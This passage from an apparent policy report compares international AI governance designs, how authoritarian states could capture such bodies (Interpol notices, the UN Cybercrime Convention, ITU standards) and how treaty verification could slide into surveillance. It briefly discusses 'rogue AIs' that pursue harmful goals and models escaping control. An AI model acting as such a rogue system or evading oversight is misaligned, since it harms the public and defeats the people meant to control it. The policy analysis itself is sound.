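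Bengio therefore wanted a network of laboratories in several democracies to develop defences against "rogue AIs", meaning dangerous systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended those goals. The laboratories would be independent, non-profit and mostly publicly funded, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. There would be several laboratories so that if one of the democracies became a dictatorship or lost control of its AI, the others would have systems of similar power.

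Bengio's plan still includes authoritarian states. The laboratories would work with a separate global body that sets safety standards for all countries, "including nondemocratic ones", and would share some of their safety methods with the whole world. This split is sensible, because a government can follow a safety standard without learning how the defences work. But Bengio doesn't say who would decide which countries count as democracies, or whether a member that stopped being one would have to leave. India would be a difficult case, since V-Dem and Freedom House disagree about whether it is a democracy.

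His current job is closer to the global half of the plan. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, he and Maria Ressa chair the UN's scientific panel on AI, which includes Chinese members.

Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI also proposed starting with a limited group. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), he suggested that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits widely, and using measures such as chip export controls to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments. The title refers to Atoms for Peace, Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 programme to offer other countries civilian nuclear technology. A non-democracy could benefit from this arrangement, but the founders would set the terms.

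In 2025 William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group, suggested Intelsat as a model for an international project to build AI. The United States and its partners founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite system. Votes depended on investment, and the American share began at about 61%. Any member of the International Telecommunication Union could join, and China did so in 1977. The Soviet Union stayed out for most of the Cold War and set up a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971.

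Intelsat shows that democracies can lead a project while letting authoritarian states buy into it. But it sold them telephone and television links, which were much less useful to secret police than a general-purpose AI would be. An AI project could keep the model on its own computers and cut off members that misused it, which would give it a form of control that sellers of cameras and chips lack.

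Hausenloy and colleagues propose open membership because a worldwide ban on training works better the more countries enforce it. They suggest that the United States and China could lead together, with an early and credible promise that every other nation may take part. They also see a conflict between openness and security, which they would resolve by letting all members join the ban but admitting only carefully vetted scientists to the laboratory. Vetting would cover expertise, conflicts of interest, security and geographical balance. Chinese or Saudi scientists could be admitted, but no government would have a right to send them.

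The If Anyone Builds It draft also has no democratic test, and it guarantees two authoritarian states a place on the agency's executive council. Five of the council's 15 seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include China and Russia, and the other ten to elected members from different regions. The draft gives authoritarian governments a share in power, whatever their record at home, because it needs their compliance.

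Ho and colleagues take a position between these views. They note that like-minded states may form a club to make decisions easier, but that other states may be harder to bring in later. For the Collaborative, they suggest excluding states that are likely to use AI in "non-peaceful ways", or admitting only states that accept international rules on AI. The first option seems to be a test of conduct, but it would not exclude a government that threatened nobody abroad and used AI to watch its own minorities.

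The table sets the main designs side by side.

| Design | What it would control | Who may join | What a non-democratic member gets and must do | States outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance organisation (2023) | Safety standards, perhaps compliance | Ideally all; possibly a club first | Gets help and perhaps access to AI; must apply the standards | Possible limits on trade and access |
| Certification (2023) | National rules for civilian frontier AI | Any state that passes the audit | Gets access to markets; must license and supervise developers | No AI-made exports to members, no advanced chips |
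| Network of laboratories (2023) | Research on defences against rogue AI | Democracies | No place in the network, but a place in a separate standards body | Receive some safety methods |
| MAGIC (2023) | All advanced training | Any state | Gets a share of the results; must ban such training at home | No advanced chips or tools to make them |
| Twenty-year halt (2024) | Superintelligence, then joint oversight | Meant to work worldwide | Must accept the same halt as others | Members try to prevent rogue development |
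| Chips for Peace (2024) | National rules for frontier AI | The United States and allies first | Gets benefits; must regulate and control exports | Export controls |
| Intelsat model (2025) | A joint project to build AI | In the original, any telecoms union member | In the original, service and votes according to investment | In the original, free to build a rival |
| MIRI draft (2025) | All large training runs and groups of chips | Any state | Gets a vote; must stop large runs and accept monitoring | No AI chips, and possible "Protective Actions" |

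### What the texts say about human rights

Of these writers, only Bengio makes human rights a purpose of his institution. He wants the laboratories to protect democracy as well as human survival, and he warns that governments could use AI to monitor what people say online and to direct the police. The human rights purpose applies to the democratic laboratories, but his plan sets no human rights conditions for the countries that would receive their safety methods.

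In the paper by Ho and colleagues, human rights appear only in the name of the Council of Europe's convention, and Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss them. In *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Akash Wasil, who also propose MAGIC, write instead that it would give the world "democratic oversight" of dangerous AI, because innovation would go ahead only once world leaders and experts had found it safe. Many of those leaders would not have won a free election, so "international oversight" would be a more accurate name.

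Trager and colleagues come closest to defending the omission. "Societal values differ", they write, and national policies should express those differences. Their example is privacy, which Europe, the United States and China approach differently. They would therefore start with threats to public safety, where agreement is easiest, and add other subjects as agreement grows. They mention algorithmic bias as a possible later subject, so their system could eventually protect equal treatment.

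OpenAI made a similar distinction in May 2023. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most powerful AI. They said this agency should focus on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say.

A narrow mandate of this kind makes Chinese membership more likely and denies China a global platform for its own rules on content. But the regulator would not address the refusals that Pan and Xu measured. Anyone who accepts that trade-off should still want the limit in writing. A clause that leaves speech to national governments would protect nobody in China, but the agreement could at least bar members from citing it as a reason to restrict speech.

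Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI, leaving out systems that a state builds for its military or intelligence services. They justify this exemption by arguing that arms control is slow and that private companies lead the field. Both points are fair, but the exemption also covers many of the models a secret police force would use.

### One authoritarian state under three proposals

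Varland is a hypothetical one-party state that is not a permanent member of the Security Council. It has one frontier laboratory with 50,000 imported H100 chips, and it exports AI-designed machinery. Its police use small language models to monitor a minority, and it has jailed the journalists who reported this.

**Certification.** To keep its export markets, Varland passes a licensing law and sets up a regulator. The IAIO's auditors check whether the regulator could stop a dangerous training run. This is the hardest part of the audit, because the regulator and the laboratory both answer to the same party. If Varland passes, the laboratory keeps working and Varland keeps exporting machinery. Varland might still not get more chips, because Trager and colleagues treat a certificate as necessary for chip exports to a country but not always sufficient. The system does not cover the police models,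 and the journalists stay in prison.

Varland's people would be somewhat safer from an accident. Its rulers would gain a certificate to show off and a licensing law they could use against any independent AI company. Those are modest gains for a government that already controls its companies.

Varland cannot join Bengio's network of laboratories, which keep their defensive research secret from it. Varland can attend the global standards body and receive some safety methods. Bengio calls for regulation everywhere, but his network has no trade penalty and no power over Varland's laboratory, which could keep training larger models. The democracies would rely on their own AI to protect them if one of those models escaped.

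This arrangement gives Varland's rulers the least, which is its main attraction for anyone worried about repression, but it also does the least to prevent an accident in Varland. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on whether defensive AI works, and Bengio himself says nobody yet knows how to build AI that is guaranteed to be safe.

Under the MIRI draft, if Varland joins, it has 120 days to list its large groups of chips and move them into declared sites. Its laboratory must stop any training run above 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, it must report its plans first and hand over all the training code, and the ISIA can order a pause. In return, Varland gets one vote in the conference of all members, can stand for election to the council, and knows that its rivals face the same limits.

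The treaty would not require anyone to report training that uses fewer than 10²² operations. An ordinary facial-recognition model needs far fewer, and small language models for monitoring social media posts could also fall below the limit. The treaty could therefore close a country's most advanced AI laboratory and leave police surveillance almost unchanged.

The If Anyone Builds It draft denies Varland AI chips and the means to make them if it stays out. Its commentary compares a non-member's creation of a single superintelligence to a large-scale nuclear war and says that others must treat it "accordingly". One article of the draft provides for "Protective Actions". In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, which suggests how far he thinks such actions might have to go.

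These threats would probably persuade a country like Varland, which imports all its chips. They would be much weaker against China, which makes some of its own, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent. The draft therefore depends on the largest authoritarian states joining willingly, which helps to explain why it offers them permanent seats.

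The journalists remain in prison under all three proposals. The outcomes differ most in who could stop a dangerous training run in Varland. Varland's own regulator could do so under certification, and an international agency could under the draft. Under Bengio's network, nobody outside Varland could stop the run.

Someone who expects AI to escape control within a few years has good reason to prefer the draft, despite its risks, while someone more afraid of lasting tyranny will prefer Bengio's network. Governments could also combine the network with certification, since Trager and colleagues say a global standard can exist alongside stricter rules within a smaller group. Varland would then have to license its laboratory to keep its markets, and would still have no access to the democracies' most sensitive research. For a country of Varland's size, this combination looks better than either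 plan alone.

### What companies and Chinese institutions want

The leading American companies have described a global body only in outline. Altman again compared it to the IAEA at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested combining a research centre like CERN with a monitor like the IAEA, under a wider body in which many countries take part. These remarks don't settle what China would have to do to join, or whether it would get chips in return.

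Anthropic's 2026 statements are more specific about China but further from a global regulator. Amodei would deny China advanced chips because it is an authoritarian rival. This conflicts with certification and MAGIC, which both use access to chips as a reward for following the rules. If China expected to be refused anyway, it would have less reason to comply. Washington would have to decide whether it wants chip controls to change China's conduct or to hold China back, because controls that never loosen can do little to change its conduct.

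*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a Chinese-led proposal from the World Internet Conference, rejects such controls altogether. It is dated November 2025, and its writers circulated it as a research paper a year later. The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual Chinese event. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who also co-wrote the certification plan. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, and the wider list of contributors includes Alibaba, Tencent, the online arm of the state broadcaster and a few Western academics.

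They want a system centred on the United Nations, with equal opportunities to develop AI and broader representation in the bodies that govern it. They describe export controls as part of a "zero-sum game mindset" that makes other countries less willing to cooperate. Their complaint about representation is fair, since most of the proposals in the table came from researchers in Britain and North America. But a UN-centred body that could not withhold anything from a state that broke the rules would depend on goodwill. Its supporters would need to propose some other penalty, such as losing votes or access to shared technology.

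Giving more governments a say would also change the regulator's agenda. According to Brookings, governments were the only group at the UN's 2026 dialogue on AI to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A regulator that answered to more governments might therefore spend more on training and computing power and less on preventing catastrophe. That could still be worthwhile if it persuaded poorer countries to join and they then enforced the safety rules.

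World Internet Conference reports that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, and that over 60% concerned security, human rights and privacy, or transparency and accountability. As an example of how to reduce risks, it offers China's Interim Measures on generative AI, which require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". A negotiator who accepted the paper's general language on safety could therefore find that some partners counted censorship as compliance.

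### Questions the proposals leave open

Only two of the designs directly address non-democratic members. Bengio keeps them out of the laboratories because of how they govern, while the If Anyone Builds It draft gives the most powerful of them permanent seats. Certification addresses them indirectly, by letting any government join if its AI rules pass. Ho and colleagues mention exclusion as a possibility without saying which states they mean. MacAskill and Hadshar's comparison with Intelsat leaves the hardest part, how a member's police would use the AI, to whoever drafts the contract, because Intelsat never had to deal with that problem as a satellite company.

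The gap is widest in the plan for MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would accept it, and say that members should share its benefits fairly. The early benefits would be tools for particular scientific tasks, such as finding new medicines, which a dictatorship could do little harm with. Later, members could receive general-purpose systems able to do a large part of economic work, if the laboratory learned to control them. A dictatorship could also use such a system to read every message in the country and identify its critics.

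"Fairly" here means fairly between states, so each government would decide who benefits at home. The IAEA's founders faced a similar problem when they offered nuclear technology to governments they did not fully trust. The IAEA's statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve any military purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no equivalent rule against police use.

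## Setting voting, staffing and legal rules against capture

If a global AI body admits enough authoritarian governments, they can outvote everyone else. But in some of the best-documented abuses of international organisations, a single member misused an everyday procedure that required no vote, such as a request for police help, and nobody stopped it in time.

### How voting rules shift power

Suppose a body has 60 members. The 35 authoritarian states hold 20% of the members' total computing power, and the 25 democracies hold 80%. Every member votes, and each group votes as a bloc.

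| Rule | Needed to pass a decision | Authoritarian members | Democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 31 members | Can decide alone | Need 6 authoritarian votes |
| Two-thirds | 40 members | Need 5 democracies | Need 15 authoritarian votes |
| Double majority | 31 members and more than half of computing power | Need democracies with more than 30% of computing power | Need 6 authoritarian votes |

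Under a simple majority, the authoritarian members could choose the director and write the budget against the wishes of every democracy. A two-thirds rule prevents this, because any 21 members can block a decision. But it also lets 21 governments protect a member that has broken the rules.

The double majority stops either group from deciding alone, though it may give one country a veto. If a single democracy held half of the computing power, as the United States probably does today, nothing could pass without it. Brazil or Kenya might find that hard to accept. The weights would also change as countries built data centres, so a Gulf monarchy could gain influence by building more of them.

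The outcome when a vote fails matters as much as the number of votes required. If suspending a member takes 40 votes, the accused government needs only 20 allies to block it. If the staff can suspend a member and overturning their decision takes 40 votes, the authoritarian bloc is five votes short. The World Trade Organization (WTO) went further and made rulings in trade disputes stand unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject them. This made the judges powerful, so governments turned to fighting over their appointment, which any member could block. Democracies can use such a veto to disable an institution too, as the United States did by blocking new appointments until the appeals body stopped working in December 2019.

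The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) has the latest worldwide count, which Democracy Without Borders reports as 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. If these 179 countries formed a body, the autocracies would have two more votes than the 90 needed for a simple majority, but they would need 28 democracies to join them to reach the 120 needed for two-thirds. They would lose their majority if three of them were reclassified as democracies.

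The United Nations has 193 members. V-Dem leaves out about twenty very small states, most of them democracies, and includes a few territories that are not UN members. A majority of the full membership is 97, so the autocracies fall slightly short by this count. But the General Assembly counts only votes for and against, so a minority of members can win if enough others abstain.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

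Russia started the UN Cybercrime Convention this way. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia presented a first draft in 2016 at a forum held under the auspices of its security service, the FSB. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to begin work on a treaty. A two-thirds rule would have required 93 votes. The Assembly later required a two-thirds majority during the drafting for any point of substance that governments could not settle by consensus.

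The resulting treaty was much narrower than Russia wanted, covering hacking, fraud and child abuse material but not extremism and subversion. Near the end of the talks, in August 2024, Iran tried to delete a clause stating that nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights. It lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. There are about 90 autocracies in the world, so many of them clearly did not support Iran. Counting authoritarian states as a bloc is therefore too pessimistic, at least for public votes on whether to delete human rights from a text.

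The convention helps investigators obtain electronic evidence from other countries. Each party must be able to intercept internet traffic in real time, but does not have to store everyone's traffic. A government may refuse a request if it has good reason to believe the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

Critics object that the duty to share evidence covers any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, and some governments punish criticism that severely. Governments also don't have to use their right to refuse, so it doesn't protect an exile whose host government is willing to help. Meduza points out that the older Budapest Convention, which 82 countries have joined, also requires real-time interception and lets governments refuse political requests. The new treaty grants similar powers, but it is open to governments that would use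 them against their critics.

In October 2025, 72 states signed the UN Cybercrime Convention in Hanoi. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime attributes the interest to real opportunities for cooperation against cybercrime, and the signatories included rivals from across the political spectrum. By 4 December 2026, 96 states had signed, including Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom but not the United States (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Only three had ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

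Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam were the first governments to accept the treaty's powers. Freedom House rated all three "not free" in 2025. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* records that each of them rejected the clause that would let other parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice. That clause is the treaty's main means of legal challenge. Qatar also opted out of three articles on sexual offences, two of which protect children.

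Some governments already want to widen the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalise the intentional spread of false information using AI, and a Russian draft that covers extremism, public disorder and "historical content". The European Union, Norway, New Zealand and the United Kingdom first want proof of a gap in existing law. The UN will discuss a protocol in January 2027.

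The convention is difficult to expand. Its parties cannot consider a protocol for adoption until there are 60 of them, and if they fail to reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting must approve it. Only governments that have ratified the convention can vote, so democracies that sign and then wait, perhaps out of caution, could leave the decision to governments that ratified quickly.

### Police notices against exiles

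Interpol, the police organisation with 196 member countries, is the clearest case of how states can abuse an international body without needing a vote. A member's police can ask it to circulate a Red Notice, a request for police worldwide to find someone and hold them for extradition. The member's police can also send a similar request, called a diffusion, to countries of their choice.

Interpol's constitution forbids activities of a "political, military, religious or racial character". Since 2016 a special task force has checked requests against this rule, considering, for example, whether another country has recognised the person as a refugee. Interpol's *Compliance and review* explains that Red Notices become visible to other members only after this check. Diffusions reach foreign police by email before the check is finished, with a warning attached.

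In July 2021 Moroccan police arrested Idris Hasan, a Uyghur on his way to seek asylum in Europe, because of a Red Notice from China. Interpol withdrew the notice the next month, but he still spent 43 months in jail, according to Tatlow's *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (2026). Verfassungsblog's *Repression Through Interpol* (2026) describes the case of Andrei Hnyot, a Belarusian filmmaker detained in Serbia for a year over a notice from Minsk that accused him of tax evasion. Democracies also abuse the system, though less often. Interpol took 13 years to delete a Japanese notice against the anti-whaling activist Paul Watson, and eventually acknowledged that the case had "political elements".

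Interpol issued a record 15,548 Red Notices in 2024, according to Red Notice Monitor's *Increasing number of Interpol Red Notices issued*. That year its task force refused or cancelled 2,462 notices and diffusions, 54% more than in 2023. That rise could reflect more abuse or better checking. People can also complain to an independent commission, which found that only 40% of the data it examined in 2024 complied with the rules, up from 26% in 2022 (Grossman Young & Hammond's *Breaking Down the Latest News from INTERPOL’s CCF*). Those figures come from challenged cases, so the overall share of notices that break the rules is probably much lower.

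In January 2026 the French news site Disclose and the BBC published findings from thousands of leaked Interpol files. Russia had more Red Notices in circulation than any other country in September 2024. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world’s most repressive regimes* reports that close to half of 194 Russian files before the complaints commission that year broke the rules.

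After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Interpol required its headquarters to approve every Russian notice and diffusion, and soon extended the controls to messages. Yet Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol* reports that Russian police, while under these controls, asked Turkey for details about a defector from Vladimir Putin's security service and got them. Belarus was also under closer supervision when it reported the opposition figure Veronika Tsepkalo's car as stolen. Police arrested her as she was about to drive from Albania into Greece. Restricting one tool had pushed the abuse into another. Disclose also found that Interpol had recently relaxed its controls on Russia.

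Oversight of messages between national police forces has weakened. In November 2025, Interpol's members voted to stop its complaints commission from reading these messages unless a recipient agrees or the commission learns of a possible violation. They had put a similar limit on Interpol's own staff the year before. Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026), in *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute*, warn that abusive states will exploit this, and cite a 2021 Interpol figure of more than 28 million messages a year. Magri and Grossman represent people who challenge notices, so they see the worst cases, but the Russian request to Turkey is the kind of abuse they fear.

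A better voting rule might not have helped. Interpol's 2026 assembly in Hong Kong formally adopted a Silver Notice for tracing criminals' assets, in a vote that Interpol (2026) describes as unanimous. Ben Keith, a lawyer who works on such cases, told Tatlow that the new notice has fewer checks than a Red Notice and could lead banks to freeze an exile's accounts. Democracies voted for it because they want to catch money launderers. An AI body could make the same mistake with alerts about the "misuse" of models if the alerts named users and every member wanted them quickly.

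### Facial recognition at the telecommunication union

Members can also shape what others do through technical standards. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), companies can propose standards alongside governments. Developing countries often adopt these standards as policy, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*. China sends the largest delegations to the ITU's study groups, and Huawei alone has reportedly made about 2,000 proposals, according to *Corporations and the Making of Public Standards in International Law*.

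In December 2019 the Financial Times published leaked documents about proposals from ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom. The companies wanted standards that would let different firms' surveillance systems, including facial recognition, work together (Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019)). One draft would have required systems to store people's race and skin colour, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. A country that bought equipment built to such a standard might get ethnic profiling by default.

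That draft did not become a standard. ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems*, the official record of one proposal, shows that the proposal moved in March 2020 to a slower approval process that gives governments a formal chance to object. In April 2021 the group agreed to stop work on it. The record gives no reason, so it is uncertain whether human rights objections ended the proposal, though the procedure changed only three months after the leak. This was attempted influence rather than capture, and the slower process may have been enough to stop it.

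The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, disagree about how serious the general problem is. OHCHR (2023) points out that states sometimes make technical standards compulsory, especially on safety, or treat compliance as evidence of lawful behaviour. It also found that the cost of taking part and limited access to documents keep many people out, according to CADE's *Relationship between human rights and technical standards explored in report*. ITIF replies in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023) that standards are not laws, and recommends relying on WTO principles, such as openness and consensus, and sending better-prepared delegates. OHCHR has the stronger argument on AI safety, because the certification plans for frontier AI would make standards a condition for trade.

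### What a narrow mandate lets the atomic energy agency do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has worked with authoritarian governments since its founding in 1957, when the Soviet Union was among its first members. Applicants must be able and willing to follow the UN Charter, but they face no separate human rights test. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors can establish whether material is missing from a plant without judging the country's form of government, so they can work in countries that would never admit a human rights monitor.

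It also lets governments vote against their usual partners. In February 2006 the agency's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions, and Russia and China voted in favour. But when the board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, Russia and China voted against the finding and were outvoted.

The IAEA's members have sometimes judged a country on more than its nuclear conduct. In 1977 they gave South Africa's seat on the board to Egypt, partly in protest against apartheid, and two years later they rejected its delegation to the annual conference. South Africa stayed a member, kept its enrichment plant closed to inspectors and built six nuclear weapons. The weapons programme had already begun, so the protest did not cause it, but the protest did not give inspectors any new access either.

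An AI body with a similar mandate could ask how many chips a data centre contains and how large a model it is training, but not why the host country has imprisoned journalists. A narrow mandate is harder to keep for AI, though, because chips, unlike enriched uranium, are also useful to censors.

### Seventeen models judged by their effect on rights

Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024), in *AI Global Governance*, examined seventeen possible models for an AI institution. They wrote this draft for two civil-society groups, Global Partners Digital and the European Center for Non-profit Law (ECNL), to influence a UN advisory board on AI. The board had named existing institutions as examples without examining their effects on human rights.

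They asked how each model's work affects people's rights and whether its structure lets those people take part or seek a remedy. They relied on public information and a few interviews. One of the seventeen, a proposed UN advisory service on digital rights, did not yet exist, so they could judge only what it might contribute. The table lists six of the others.

| Model | Main concern | Remedy if used for AI |
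|---|---|---|
| CERN | Civil society has no part in decisions | Keep its scientific independence, but let outside groups contribute |
| IAEA | It both promotes and polices a technology, and existing nuclear powers dominate the board | Reconsider the double mandate and rebalance the board |
| International Civil Aviation Organization | Sharing security data can aid surveillance, and the US provides a fifth of the funding | Spread the funding and guard against improper influence |
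| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Little transparency, and no redress for people it harms | Do not use it as a model |
| UN human rights committees | States trade votes when they elect experts | Keep the open procedures, but choose experts differently |
| UK AI Safety Institute | No explicit commitment to judge risks by their effect on rights | Include human rights in safety assessments |

The assessment of the FATF matters most for existing proposals, because Trager and colleagues use the FATF as a precedent for certification. A certification body could copy the FATF's blacklist but add an appeals procedure for charities and others that the rules harm.

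Canales and colleagues' criticism that the IAEA can create standards but not enforce them is partly unfair. It is broadly true of the agency's advice on reactor safety, but the agency's agreements on nuclear material are binding, and its board can report violations to the Security Council.

They recommend that the UN begin with scientific research, risk monitoring and coordination, and build more agreement before it tries enforcement. They also want it to assess the effect on human rights before creating any new body. Postponing enforcement limits the damage a captured institution could do, since a bad scientific report harms fewer people than a bad inspection order. But anyone who expects a catastrophe soon will object that it also delays the powers that might prevent one.

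### Safeguards and what they cost

**A narrow mandate** gives a captured body less power to misuse. Its founders could list the dangers it covers, exclude speech and assembly, and require a double majority to add anything. The Russian and Chinese proposals for the cybercrime treaty show why the list should be protected from the start. The drawbacks are that the body would leave police AI alone and that new dangers may have to wait for a vote that either group can block.

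**Independent staff** would decide technical questions without instructions from their governments, as the IAEA's statute requires of its employees. But a written rule can't protect them from pressure at home. Meng Hongwei, Interpol's president and a Chinese vice minister, disappeared on a trip to China in 2018, and a Chinese court later jailed him for bribery. A body could give sensitive decisions to mixed teams and limit the number of officials on loan from any one government, but it would lose some expertise because so many AI specialists work in the United States and China.

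Staff also need legal immunity, or a hostile government could prosecute them for an unwelcome finding. But immunity can leave victims without a court to turn to. Bromund, Magri and Grossman (2026) warn in *The Need to Reject Interpol's Privileges and Immunities Agreement* that a proposed agreement on Interpol's immunities would make it easier for autocracies to persecute exiles. An AI body that wants immunity should offer an independent tribunal in exchange, and pay for enough judges to avoid the delays at Interpol's complaints commission.

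**Published reasons** let outsiders see whether a body applies its rules evenly. When Interpol refuses a request, it explains why to the police force that made it, but it does not publish the number of notices by country. Its spokesperson told Tatlow that confidentiality encourages "constructive engagement" and that disclosure could harm police work. This argument has some merit, since governments may report fewer AI incidents if each one makes the news. But Amnesty International USA objects that Interpol's failures became public only because of a whistleblower. An AI body could publish each decision and yearly figures for every member, and withhold technical details that would help someone build a weapon.

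**Refusing politically motivated requests** works best before anyone acts on them, as Hasan's case shows. But review takes time, and a warning about an escaped model is too urgent to wait for it. The body could send technical details at once and withhold anything that identifies a person until staff have checked it. These checks would sometimes delay the arrest of a real criminal. The body would also need to be able to read every message sent through its system, which police and intelligence agencies in democracies may resist as strongly as those in Russia.

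**Suspension** has to cover every tool a member could abuse, or the member will abuse those it keeps, as Belarus did with the stolen car. It should withdraw votes, staff posts, shared technology and the right to request information about people, but leave safety warnings in place. Even then, suspension may harm ordinary people. After the Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, Russians could no longer take new abuses by their government to the European Court of Human Rights.

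Democracies can leave the body as a last resort, and the threat of leaving can restrain a majority that needs their money or chips. But leaving gives up influence over what the body does next. The United States was outside UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, when its members adopted their recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. It rejoined in 2023, partly because the Biden administration thought China had been gaining influence in its absence. Authoritarian members can also leave, as North Korea did when it withdrew from the IAEA in 1994 during a dispute over inspections.

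Founders could make exit less drastic by having the body's powers expire every five years unless a double majority renewed them. In the 60-member example, the democracies could then end a captured institution without withdrawing one by one. The authoritarian members could end it too, perhaps when its inspectors were close to uncovering wrongdoing, so the duty to report serious accidents should continue even if the other powers lapse.

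## Keeping inspection from becoming surveillance

Governments that distrust one another will want to check that the others are keeping an AI agreement, which requires collecting information. Inspectors could learn much of what they need from chips, buildings and power meters. But some proposals would also have them question researchers, screen what people ask AI models and review papers before publication, and a government could use the same powers to find its critics.

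### What inspectors would observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how states could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Companies would confidentially declare which chips they own and what they use them for, and inspectors would look for false or missing declarations.

To find missing chips, inspectors would trace random samples from the factory to their eventual destruction. To find hidden work on declared chips, they would attach power sensors and compare the electricity used with what the declared work should need. They could check a training run by repeating random parts of it on trusted computers and comparing the results.

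*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) addresses the harder problem of enforcing a ban on research that makes AI more capable. Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 measures, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices, offices where personal phones are forbidden, sting operations, and automated screening of what people ask AI models. He warns that some of these measures may turn out to be undesirable.

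| What inspectors check | Who would see the data | How a government could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and locations | Chipmakers, national regulators and inspectors | Find independent companies and cut off their computing power |
| Data-centre power use | The owner, and inspectors on site | Treat an unexplained reading as grounds to close a company |
| Large training runs | Ideally, only an automated checking program | Steal a model, or search stored data for personal details |
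| Laboratory staff | Inspectors, employers and perhaps the home government | Identify disloyal employees and their contacts |
| Research papers | Reviewers, before publication | Suppress studies of censorship or police technology |

Chip records and power readings reveal little about ordinary people if small owners are exempt. But registering every powerful home computer would resemble what Romania's communist government did in 1983, when it made typewriter owners register their machines and give the police a sample of the type. These records helped it trace anonymous leaflets.

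Checks on how companies use a finished model are more intrusive than they look, because inspectors may need a record of what users typed. Baker and colleagues note that such records could contain medical data or classified intelligence. The records would also let the police see who had asked a chatbot how to organise a protest, even if no foreign inspector ever opened them.

Scher suggests that states sponsor research into better lie detectors, for use on high-risk researchers and on officials who might know of secret projects. Baker and colleagues agree that better lie detection could make interviews more reliable, but they decline to recommend developing it because it could be abused. Their caution seems right, since a device that worked on researchers would also work on dissidents, and no treaty could stop police from using it.

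Democracies also need limits on these powers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points out that technology can support authoritarian practices under any kind of government.

### When monitoring moves from sites to people

A regime that inspects only clusters of thousands of chips would cover perhaps a few thousand industrial sites. Monitoring researchers would affect many more people. Scher cites estimates ranging from thousands (the technical staff of frontier companies) to tens of millions (all software engineers and employees of AI chip companies), and considers tens of thousands reasonable.

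Falling training costs push a regime from sites towards people. Let D be the number of operations needed today to train a dangerous model, and h the time in which better methods halve that number. M is the most that a site just small enough to escape inspection could perform in one training run. Inspecting sites stops being enough after

t = h × log₂(D ÷ M)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a dangerous model now takes 10²⁶ operations and that this requirement halves every year. If inspectors ignore sites with up to 1,000 H100 chips, the largest unwatched site could perform about 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The requirement would fall to that level in about 3.7 years. With a threshold of 16 chips, as in the MIRI draft, this would take about 9.7 years. The lower threshold gains six years but brings universities and small companies under inspection. Faster chips would shorten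 both periods.

Baker and colleagues accept that no regime can hold back a fixed capability forever. They see verification as a way to give governments time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire them. A government that insisted on preventing this permanently would eventually have to monitor people.

Inspectors may have to start monitoring how people use AI sooner if dangerous models can be freely downloaded. Checking who trains a model would then no longer prevent its misuse, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Scher's proposed screening of prompts and answers would give high confidence only if it covered virtually every relevant group of chips. AI companies already screen for prohibited uses, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but a government could just as easily add strikes and demonstrations.

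If AI systems did most AI research, inspectors might have less reason to monitor human researchers. Scher points out that monitoring software raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. But anyone with a copy of such a system could do research in secret, so finding hidden chips would become even more important.

The founders of an inspection regime should decide in advance what happens when site inspections are no longer enough. Rights are safest if the inspectors' powers never expand automatically. Governments would have to agree to any new power over individuals, and if they didn't, the limit on AI training would lapse and they would have to rely on their defences.

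### The fear of permanent tyranny

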